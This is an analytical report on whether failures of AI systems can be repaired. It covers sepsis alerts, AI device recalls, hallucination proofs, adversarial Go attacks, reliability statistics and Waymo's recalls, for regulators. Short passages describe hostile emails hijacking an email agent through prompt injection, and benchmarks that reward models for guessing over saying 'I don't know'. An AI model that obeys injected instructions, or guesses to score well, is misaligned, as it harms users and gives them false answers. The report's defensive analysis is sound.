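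The new version's accuracy still varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 26% of alerts were correct in Oregon and 13% in Michigan. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the program cannot score them reliably. In Michigan, that excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

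Many of the remaining false alerts follow from the rarity of sepsis. If *p* is the share of patients who develop it, *d* the share of those patients the program detects, and *f* the share of other patients who trigger an alert, then

share of alerts that are correct = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

At MetroHealth in Cleveland, *p* was 1.8%, *d* was 60% and *f* was only 4%, but four in five alerts were false. To make half of them correct while catching as many cases, *f* would have to fall to about 1.1%. Whether this many false alerts is tolerable depends on what happens after an alert. A nurse can check five patients to find one with sepsis, but a hospital should not automatically give all five antibiotics.

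### Early recalls of medical devices

Epic's program is a single case, but *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the same process.

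Failures that appear so early come more often from faults or mismatches present from the start than from gradual change in the patients. Testing before release might have found these problems. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty.

The study gives less evidence on whether the failures could be repaired. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, a category that describes the symptom rather than the cause. A bug, use in an unsuitable hospital or a limit of the method could each produce a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the study 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may mean that no repair exists or that some customers haven't installed one.

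The figure for early recalls may also be too high. Lee and colleagues had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for only a year is an early one. They also counted each pair of device and recall number separately, so one underlying fault could count several times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

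A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues also found that few devices had formally left the market. This fits the idea that most of the faults were repairable, although a manufacturer may keep selling a device with a lasting flaw.

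### Claims that no repair will work

Some flaws may come from the method itself. Both developers and critics claim this, and their support ranges from mathematical proof to repeated failed repairs.

#### False statements

The best-developed proof concerns *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies base models, which are trained to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training to make them useful.

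Their argument starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any base model can serve as a recogniser: count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as false otherwise. If this recogniser makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many false statements. In its simplest form, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

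Here δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Standard base training pushes δ towards zero.

Birthdays show what this means in practice, because no pattern lets a model work out a birthday it hasn't seen. Let *s* be the share of training examples about birthdays that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, and *N* the total number of examples. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers. With at least 99% probability,

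error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

If *s* is 20%, δ is zero and *N* is 100 million, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%. The proof assumes training text without errors, and the errors in real text would probably make the model wrong more often.

But a model can avoid the error by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a list of stored answers and a calculator, and declined every other question. The bound doesn't rule this out, because such a program has a large δ. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and people mostly use models that have had further training.

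They say hallucinations persist in those later models largely because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scored better by guessing. They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence the user requires. If *t* is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and 0 by declining.

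A system becomes less useful when it declines to answer questions. Suppose a medical information service gets 100 of every 1,000 questions wrong, and a new version gets 10 wrong but leaves 250 unanswered. If users need those answers, the developer has reduced the error rate partly by limiting what the service can be used for. A regulator should therefore set both a maximum share of false answers and a minimum share of questions answered.

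The proof doesn't cover every false statement either. In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for base training to produce errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in the training text, such as references to published articles. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained non-existent references, apparently written by AI. The developer of a model that invents references could not use this proof to show that the fault can't be fixed.

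Kalai and colleagues also give an example of a failure that looked much more permanent than it was. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and two rival models did about as badly. A technical limit was a plausible cause, because such models process text in chunks of several letters. But DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly, so the limit applied to answering without that reasoning.

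#### Prompt injection

David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because language models do not separate instructions from other text. This is a good reason to expect the flaw in any model with that design, including a rival's model or next year's. But the warning is an engineering judgement about the current design, and it does not rule out a future design that separates instructions from other text.

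A developer can also reduce the harm without removing the flaw. Pan and colleagues recommend that a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, check every action against what the user has authorised. Suppose 2% of hostile emails take control of an agent, and the checker stops 95% of the resulting harmful actions. Of 10,000 hostile emails, 200 would take control of the agent but only 10 would do harm. The real number could be much higher, because attackers would look for harmful actions that the checker allows.

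#### Go programs

The evidence for the third claim comes from repairs that failed. Researchers had found that simple tricks could beat programs that play the board game Go far better than any human, often by luring them into losing a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

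The failure of three defences in 2024 is evidence of a lasting flaw, but it is easy to overrate. If a repairable flaw had a 50% chance of surviving any one defence, it would survive three independent defences one time in eight. A permanent flaw would always survive, so the likelihood ratio would be 8 in favour of permanence. But two of the three defences relied on training against examples of attacks, so they may have failed for the same reason, and the true ratio is probably lower. The failures also don't rule out that a defence nobody had tried would work.

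#### When a lasting flaw is tolerable

Even a flaw that no one can remove may be acceptable. A Go program that loses to specially trained attackers can still be an excellent practice partner for ordinary players. For more serious uses, Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure of risk:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

Suppose an email assistant receives 2,000 hostile messages a year and one in 1,000 takes control of it. If the assistant can only write summaries, and each misleading summary costs $10 to correct, the expected loss is $20 a year. If it can make payments, and each successful attack costs $50,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Only the second loss is likely to be more than a regulator would tolerate.

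Average severity is hard to estimate from a short record. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a regulator that has seen only harmless failures could greatly underestimate the expected loss.

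## Measuring whether the failure rate is falling

A developer that has found the cause of a failure will usually say that its system is improving. The regulator can check this claim against the failure record, since repairs that work should make failures rarer. Engineers call this decline in the failure rate *reliability growth*. It supports a diagnosis of temporary shortfall only if the decline is real and will go far enough.

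### The power-law model

In 1964 the engineer James Duane noticed a pattern in test records of generators, jet engines and other machines. When he plotted the average failure rate to date against total running time, both on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. Larry Crow later built a statistical model on this pattern for AMSAA, the US Army's office for analysing equipment. The US Department of Defense's reliability handbook gives the details of this *power-law* or *Crow-AMSAA* model. The expected number of failures by exposure *T* is

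expected failures = λ*T*^β

In this formula λ only sets the scale and is no longer the failure rate itself. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve:

current rate = λβ*T*^(β−1)

The failure rate falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. Improvement slows over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the developer with rarer ones.

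If *n* failures happened at exposures *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the estimate is

β = *n* / [ln(*T*/*t*₁) + ln(*T*/*t*₂) + … + ln(*T*/*t*ₙ)]

The matching estimate of λ is *n*/*T*^β, which makes the current rate β × *n*/*T*. So β is the current rate divided by the average rate so far.

Suppose a new fleet fails six times in its first million miles, after 20,000, 60,000, 130,000, 250,000, 420,000 and 700,000 miles, and the developer repairs each fault as it appears. The six logarithms are 3.91, 2.81, 2.04, 1.39, 0.87 and 0.36. They add up to 11.38, so β is 6/11.38, or about 0.53. The fleet has averaged 6 failures per million miles, but its current rate is about 3.2 per million.

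The model also predicts how long further improvement will take. To halve the failure rate, the fleet has to multiply its total mileage by 2^(1/(1−β)), which is about 4.3 here, so it needs another 3.3 million miles. The rate would fall to 1 failure per million miles after about 11.4 million miles in total. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a typical β of 0.4 to 0.7 for industrial improvement programmes. In that range, halving the rate requires multiplying the total mileage by between 3 and 10.

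### How much a short record can show

Six failures are too few to be sure that the fleet is improving. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* describes Crow's method for calculating the uncertainty in β from the chi-squared distribution. For six failures, the distribution has 12 degrees of freedom, and 95% of its values lie between 4.40 and 23.34. Dividing both numbers by twice the sum of the logarithms gives an interval for β from about 0.19 to 1.03. Since this interval includes 1, the record is compatible with no improvement.

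The current rate is even less certain. NIST corrects a bias in the estimate of β by replacing *n* with *n* − 1, which lowers β to 0.44 and the current rate to 2.6 per million. Its approximate formula then gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 9.7 per million for the current rate. If the tolerable level is 1 per million, the fleet may already have reached it, or its rate may be nearly ten times as high.

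Seven failures with the same estimate of β would be just enough to rule out a constant rate. If β were 0.8, it would take about 70. A regulator will rarely be able to confirm a slow decline in the rate of serious accidents, because that would require dozens of them to happen first.

Larger records can also be ambiguous. In one Department of Defense example, an aircraft had 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in successive periods of 20 flight hours. The power-law model gives a β of 0.75 and passes a standard test of fit, with a score of 5.5 against a limit of 7.8. But a constant rate of 9.8 failures per period would pass the same kind of test, with a score of 8.4 against a limit of 9.5, because passing shows only that the data do not clearly contradict the model.

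The estimate also depends on where the record starts. If the six-failure fleet had driven 200,000 miles without a failure before the count began, including those miles would raise β from 0.53 to 0.93, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear. A regulator should therefore set the starting point by a rule, such as the first mile on public roads, before it sees the failure data.

The power law fits language models less well than it fits machines. The Department of Defense warns that the power law fails when repairs cause large jumps in reliability, and retraining a language model can change thousands of answers at once. The data needed to calculate a failure rate are also often missing. Pan and colleagues point out that public registries of AI incidents record what went wrong but not how much people used the system. For software agents, they suggest counting failures per task-hour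 or per tool call and recording which version was running.

### Estimating the residual failure rate

The power-law model does not allow for a fault that nobody can repair. Whenever β is below 1, the predicted failure rate keeps falling towards zero, so any shortfall looks temporary if the regulator is willing to wait.

The six failures fit a very different account equally well. Suppose a permanent fault causes 2.5 failures per million miles, and early bugs that have almost gone caused about 3.5 more in the first million. If the bugs disappeared at a suitable pace, the record is slightly more probable under this account than under the power law. The two accounts also predict similar numbers of failures over the next 3 million miles, 6.5 under the power law and 7.5 with the permanent fault. Over the next 10 million miles, they predict about 15 and 25. Even then, a regulator that used 20 failures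 as the cutoff would choose the wrong account about one time in seven.

It can be quicker to estimate the residual failure rate directly from the causes of the failures. The handbook's planning formula uses averages for all faults, but once engineers know the causes they can add up what will be left of each fault:

residual rate = rate of faults left unrepaired + sum over repairable faults of [rate × (1 − effectiveness of the repair)]

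The taxis stopped on the rails five times in a million crossings. Suppose engineers trace three of the stops to a planning error, which new software would make 80% less frequent, and two to a sensor that cannot see past a lorry. With new software alone, the residual rate is 2 + 3 × 0.2, or 2.6 per million. That is well above the tolerable rate of 1, so the best estimate is that the safety problem is fundamental. If the regulator also counts a new sensor as feasible, and it prevents 90% of the sensor failures, the residual rate is 0.2 + 0.6, or 0.8 per million. The shortfall is then temporary, but only in theory until someone fits the sensors.

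These estimates are imprecise because they rest on few failures. Two sensor failures in a million crossings are compatible with a true rate from 0.24 to 7.2 per million. The regulator can narrow this range much faster by testing the sensor behind lorries on a closed track than by waiting for more cars to stop on the rails.

The Department of Defense gives a larger example using simulated data. A system ran for 400 hours and failed 42 times. Ten failures came from faults that the developer would leave alone. The other 32 came from 16 faults that it would repair, with repairs estimated to be 46% to 92% effective. After the repairs, those 16 faults would be expected to cause 7.8 failures in another 400 hours. The estimated residual rate is therefore (10 + 7.8)/400, or 0.045 failures per hour, compared with 0.105 before the repairs. The simulation's settings imply a true residual rate of about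 0.05, so the estimate was slightly too low.

The system's failure rate would not fall to 0.045 immediately after these repairs, because some faults had not yet caused a failure and the developer could not have repaired them. The handbook estimates how quickly new faults were still appearing at the end of the test and uses this to predict a rate of about 0.066 just after the repairs. The repaired system would still fail too often if the tolerable level were 0.06, but that shortfall would be temporary, whereas a tolerable level of 0.04 would mean the system had a fundamental safety problem.

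The effectiveness figures are usually engineers' judgements. To reach a tolerable level of 0.05, the repairs would have to prevent at least 69% of the 32 failures. The engineers' figures imply 76%, so if that is too high by more than about 7 percentage points, the repairs would fall short. The method also assumes that no repair creates a new fault, but retraining a model can easily create one. And it works only if the developer makes all the repairs after the count ends, because a fault repaired halfway through has had less time to cause failures.

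### What California's test records show

Tests of self-driving cars provide a rare public record for measuring a trend in failures. California requires companies that test these cars with a driver on board to report every *disengagement*, when the car leaves self-driving mode because its software has failed or someone judges it unsafe to continue. Since December 2017, the reports have included exact dates and each car's monthly mileage. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public repository that includes a cleaned version of the first two years of these reports.

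Pan and colleagues used this version to estimate how four companies' disengagement rates changed from month to month. They fitted a model in which the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. The table adds 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
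| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The rates clearly fell at Cruise and Pony AI. Cruise's rate was falling fast enough to halve in about ten months. Waymo had the lowest average rate but no clear trend, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it was more honest to keep monitoring it than to report progress. Zoox's rate looked flat, but Zoox had driven too little for a firm conclusion.

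How close Waymo's fall in disengagements comes to statistical significance depends on how much random variation the analyst allows for. Under the Poisson distribution, the variance of a count equals its average. The variance of Waymo's monthly disengagement counts around the trend was about twice that, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the cars changed routes. If Pan and colleagues had ignored this, the standard error would have been 0.011 instead of 0.016, and the fall would have looked almost statistically significant.

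*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same records, was more optimistic. It followed individual cars and fitted several kinds of curve. The best simple curve for Waymo falls from nearly 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. Yili Hong worked on both studies, so the disagreement comes from their methods rather than from rival research groups. The earlier study used more detailed data, but its main model assumed Poisson variation, which is inconsistent with the monthly totals.

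In Hong and colleagues' fitted curve, Pony AI's disengagement rate falls a hundredfold, from 10 per 1,000 miles to about 0.1. But all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. The rate probably did fall, though the size of the estimated drop depends heavily on those two cars.

### Why disengagements are a weak proxy for crashes

Researchers study disengagements because they are far more common than crashes, but fewer disengagements may not mean that the cars are safer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that it is wrong to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. A driver may take over because of nerves or an uncomfortable ride, even when there is no danger. A driver may also miss a real danger that passes without harm, so no disengagement is recorded.

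These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to change as the cars improve. A driver who trusts the car pays less attention and is slower to step in. Suppose a fleet meets 10 dangerous situations in 100,000 miles and its drivers catch 90% of them. They record 9 disengagements and miss 1 danger. The software then improves and the cars meet only 8 dangerous situations over the same distance, but the drivers are less attentive and catch only 70%. Disengagements fall 38%, from 9 to 5.6, while missed dangers rise from 1 to 2.4.

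Companies can also lower the figure on purpose, for example by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. The California records that Hong and colleagues used do not include speed or road type, so a company could appear to improve by moving its tests to quieter streets.

A regulator can best use disengagements as cases to investigate. It can replay each one in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in, and count only those that would have ended in a collision. This takes much more work than counting reports, and it becomes impossible once companies remove the drivers. The regulator then has to rely on crashes and near misses.

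### When an update breaks the trend

Even a real, well-measured trend describes past versions of the system. Zhao and colleagues object that a falling failure rate does not mean every update is an improvement. The regulator most needs to know how safe the system is after its latest update, but a forecast based on the trend cannot reflect a bad update until failures start to occur.

For the six-failure fleet, the forecast would react slowly to a sudden rise in the failure rate. Suppose an update at 1 million miles raises the true rate from 3.2 to 10 failures per million miles, and the next failure comes 100,000 miles later. Adding that failure to the record raises the model's estimate only to 3.7. After three failures in the 300,000 miles since the update, the estimate is still 4.7, less than half the true rate. The estimate lags because the record includes the old version's miles, as the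 pooled taxi record did.

A trend is still useful for planning. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They checked each model's forecasts against later disengagements and corrected for its past errors. They recommend the method for deciding how much testing to schedule, but the later paper explicitly rejects using it to decide whether a car is safe enough.

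The same caution applies to acceptance tests. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) designs tests both with and without assuming that reliability will improve. The tests balance the risk of passing an unreliable fleet against the risk of failing a reliable one. If the planner assumes that reliability will improve, a fleet can pass partly because of changes its developer has not yet made. A regulator should use the version without that assumption unless it is prepared to test again after each update.

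### Conservative Bayesian inference

A regulator could instead judge the current version by combining its test record with other evidence, such as an inspection of its design. With Bayesian statistics, the regulator would start with a *prior*, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive. But when failures are rare, the choice of prior can largely determine the conclusion, and few experts can honestly give a probability for every rate.

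Zhao and colleagues propose a method they call *conservative Bayesian inference*. The expert states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal *g*. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

If no failures occur, the least favourable prior is simple. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly *g* and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above *p*, the highest rate that the regulator will accept. Each mile without a failure favours the lower rate, and after *n* miles the likelihood ratio is e^((*p* − *g*)*n*). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the required distance satisfies

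θ/(1 − θ) × e^((*p* − *g*)*n*) = 19

and therefore

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − *g*)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far driverless cars must drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their goal is one hundredth of the human death rate. The table extends the calculation to more confidence levels and to the taxis, for which the tolerable level is 1 stop per million crossings and the goal is 0.1 per million.

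| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Crossings without a stop on the rails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None | None |

Kalra and Paddock's standard method requires 275 million miles of testing. Strong evidence about the design can reduce that by three quarters, which would shorten the test for the taxis from about three years to ten months.

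In the last row, someone who is already 95% confident that the cars meet the goal needs no test at all. The method is conservative about everything except this initial confidence, which is dangerous because a developer has an incentive to set it high. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on a separate safety program, such as one that only brings the car to a halt and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. They also suggest considering how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. A regulator could ask an independent assessor to set the figure before testing begins.

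The method requires much more testing once failures occur. After 43 deaths, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is at least 20% below the human one would take 79 billion miles, even starting from 90% confidence in the goal, compared with 5 billion under the standard calculation. No amount of testing can support a claim that the cars are safer than the original goal, because the expert has not said how likely lower rates are.

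Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to pass from a starting confidence of 90%. The distance that the new version must drive depends on how confident the regulator is that it is no worse than the old one:

- At 100% confidence, it needs no further miles.
- At 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
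- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

In the 80% case, the new version surprisingly has to drive further than the old one did. Testing of the old version began with 90% confidence that it met a very demanding goal, whereas testing of the new one begins with only a weaker assurance that it is no worse than the old one. Beyond a certain point, extra miles by the old version even increase the distance the new one must drive. This is because a nearly perfect record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse.

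A developer that wants to count the old version's miles as evidence of the new version's safety therefore has to show why the update could not have made the system more dangerous. It might show that the update did not change the emergency-stop program, and that this program can still handle the new driving software's failures.

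## Testing whether a repair has worked

A failure rate can fall for many reasons, but a regulator deciding whether to lift a restriction usually needs to know whether the developer's latest repair caused the fall. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows how hard that can be to establish. The company made three repairs in seven months, and its cars drove into closed lanes again after each one.

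### Waymo's freeway repairs

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo describes these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they recall a vehicle. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to help the cars notice and respond to closures.

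On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said his car was doing 70 miles per hour in the closed lane. Waymo stopped its freeway trips and traced the problem to its software, which sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

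Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a human driver. The recall form NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms, but an amended version of 2 July gives the details. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also took new steps to keep cars out of planned construction zones and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Engadget reported on 29 July that the freeway service was starting again.

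In the autumn the failure mode returned after a repair meant to remove it, which is called a *recurrence*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a further change to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this change as a software update. On 9 November three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones.

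None of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then halted freeway trips nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars on 19 November. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

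### How many miles a repair needs

Suppose a fleet entered closed lanes once per 100,000 freeway miles before a repair, and the developer promises that the repair will cut this rate to a tenth. The regulator can weigh that promise against the possibility that the repair did nothing. If *r*₀ is the old rate and *r*₁ the promised one, then *k* recurrences in *n* miles give a likelihood ratio in favour of the repair of

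(*r*₁/*r*₀)^*k* × e^((*r*₀ − *r*₁)*n*)

With these rates the ratio is 0.1^*k* × e^(0.9*m*), where *m* is the distance in hundreds of thousands of miles. Each recurrence divides the odds that the repair worked by ten, whenever it happens, and each 100,000 miles without one multiplies them by about 2.5. The table gives these odds for a regulator that starts from even odds.

| Freeway miles since the repair | No recurrence | One recurrence | Two recurrences |
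|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 41 |
| 200,000 | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 1 to 17 |
| 333,000 | 20 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 500,000 | 90 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,100 to 1 | 810 to 1 | 81 to 1 |

A large fleet can cover these distances quickly. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. If 5% of those miles were on freeways, the fleet would cover 333,000 freeway miles in a little over three weeks.

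A regulator should not reject a repair because of a single recurrence, since even a repair that really cut the rate tenfold would have a 28% chance of at least one recurrence in its first 333,000 miles. After one recurrence, another 256,000 miles without a failure would bring the odds that the repair worked back to what they were before the recurrence.

The calculation is more fragile than it looks in the table, because it covers only two possibilities, and a repair might instead halve the failure rate. After 333,000 miles without a failure, the odds of a tenfold cut rather than a halving are less than 4 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 750,000 miles. The result also depends on the starting odds. If earlier repairs have failed and the regulator starts at 4 to 1 against the new one, reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the repair takes 487,000 miles.

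Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can enter a closed lane only where it meets one. Suppose the developer improves the software and also routes the cars around half of the closures. If the failure rate per mile depends on how many closures the cars meet, 333,000 miles test the software only as much as 167,000 would have before, and the odds reach 4.5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Waymo's change of 6 November was likewise meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. To test the software itself, a regulator would need to know how many closures the cars approached.

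### Counting closures instead of cars

The 13 incidents in Waymo's June filing happened on only three days. If the seven cars that failed on 18 May count as seven independent failures, the odds that the April repair did not work rise by a factor of ten million, but only by a factor of ten if they count as one failure.

The lower figure is much closer to the truth, because all seven cars ran similar software and drove between cones in the same metropolitan area on the same day.

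When several cars enter one closure in succession, the operator has also failed in a different way, by not warning the later cars after the first one went in. Better cone-recognition software would not fix this, but a rule that closes a stretch of road to the whole fleet after one entry might. The regulator should count every car when estimating the danger to construction workers, because each one could hit somebody.

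News reports count the November entries differently. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes three cars entering a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame as one incident, while Rivers counts three incidents on 9 November. If a regulator had put the odds that a repair had worked at 20 to 1 in favour, one incident would lower them to 2 to 1 in favour, and three independent incidents would make them 50 to 1 against.

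The date is also uncertain. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but the recall filing has three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. These may be two separate events. Waymo made its change on 6 November, so entries on 9 November would mean that the change had failed within three days, while earlier entries would not be evidence about it. A regulator can settle both questions by asking for each car's location, time and software version.

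### A poor repair or a lasting flaw

If the problem recurs after a repair, that is evidence that the repair failed, but much weaker evidence that no repair will work. The engineers may have misunderstood the cause or fixed only one of several.

Suppose that in April a regulator thought there was a 20% chance that closed freeway lanes were a fundamental safety problem for Waymo's cars. The table shows how the later events might have changed that estimate. The probabilities are illustrative, and each group of cars counts as one event.

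| Event | Probability if the problem is fundamental | Probability if the shortfall is temporary | Chance afterwards that it is fundamental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars enter closures in May despite the April changes | 100% | 80% | 24% |
| Waymo traces the entries to specific software faults | 60% | 90% | 17% |
| Cars enter closures in the autumn despite the June software | 100% | 50% | 29% |
| Cars enter closures on 9 November despite the latest change | 100% | 80% | 34% |

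The April changes were operational and the November change was rushed, so either could easily have failed even if the underlying fault was repairable. The June software was a more serious attempt, so its failure is stronger evidence of a fundamental problem. The table omits the pause, the recall and the installation of the software because these steps by Waymo don't show how the repaired cars behave.

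By the end, the regulator would still consider a temporary shortfall about twice as likely as a fundamental problem, but it should have lost nearly all confidence in the June software. If the cars had driven 500,000 freeway miles since June and the eight autumn incidents had come from only three closures, the odds, using the rates above, would be 11 to 1 that the software had no effect rather than cutting the rate tenfold.

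The June repair may still have helped. Cars entered closures 13 times in the five weeks from 11 April to 18 May, and Rivers reports eight incidents in a similar period in the autumn. Waymo had meanwhile extended its freeway service to Miami and Austin. If its freeway mileage had doubled, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 70%. This comparison is rough, because it counts cars instead of closures and both periods were chosen because failures happened in them, but a partial success is plausible.

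A regulator can act before deciding which of these explanations is right. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes California's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying the Burlingame entries occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". That is a good reason to stop trusting the existing repair, even if the next one has a fair chance of working.

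### School buses and flooded roads

Two of Waymo's other recalls help to show what a recurrence can mean.

| Recall | Fault described in the filing | Repair | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025, 3,067 cars | After a software update, cars wrongly concluded that they were blocking a stopped bus and drove on | New software, installed 5 to 17 November 2025 | Cars passed more stopped buses in January 2026. Waymo reports no citations since March |
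| Flooded roads, May 2026, 3,791 cars | On faster roads, cars slowed for deep water but might not stop | Limits on when and where the cars drive, from 20 April. The final remedy came later | Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May. By October it said it had fixed the problem |
| Closed freeway lanes, June 2026, 3,871 cars | Cars failed to recognise construction zones or gave other hazards priority | New software, installed 16 to 29 June | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November, then three on 9 November |

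The school-bus fault looked especially easy to repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

But complaints continued. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five incidents after Waymo had assured the district that the software was up to date. If these happened before 17 November, some of the cars may not yet have had the new software. A delayed update can't explain the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining.

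The January incidents may not have had the same cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in one of them a car stopped behind a school bus and sent a remote worker a request for help. The worker wrongly confirmed that there were no children, and the car drove on. The November software could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this. The incident counts as a recurrence of the failure mode because the result for the children is the same, but the remedy is better training for remote workers or a rule that they cannot override a bus's stop signal.

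Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is fairly strong evidence of improvement. Before the repair, it received about 1.7 citations a week linked to the fault, a rate that would have produced more than 30 over 20 school weeks. Chance cannot explain a fall from 30 to zero, though less enforcement or less driving near schools might. Waymo also says that it has made significant improvements around school buses, so later repairs may be responsible. If so, the shortfall was temporary even though the November 2025 repair was inadequate.

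In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40-mile-per-hour road and drove on at reduced speed. The company imposed interim limits the same day, but NHTSA required an amended report describing the actual remedy.

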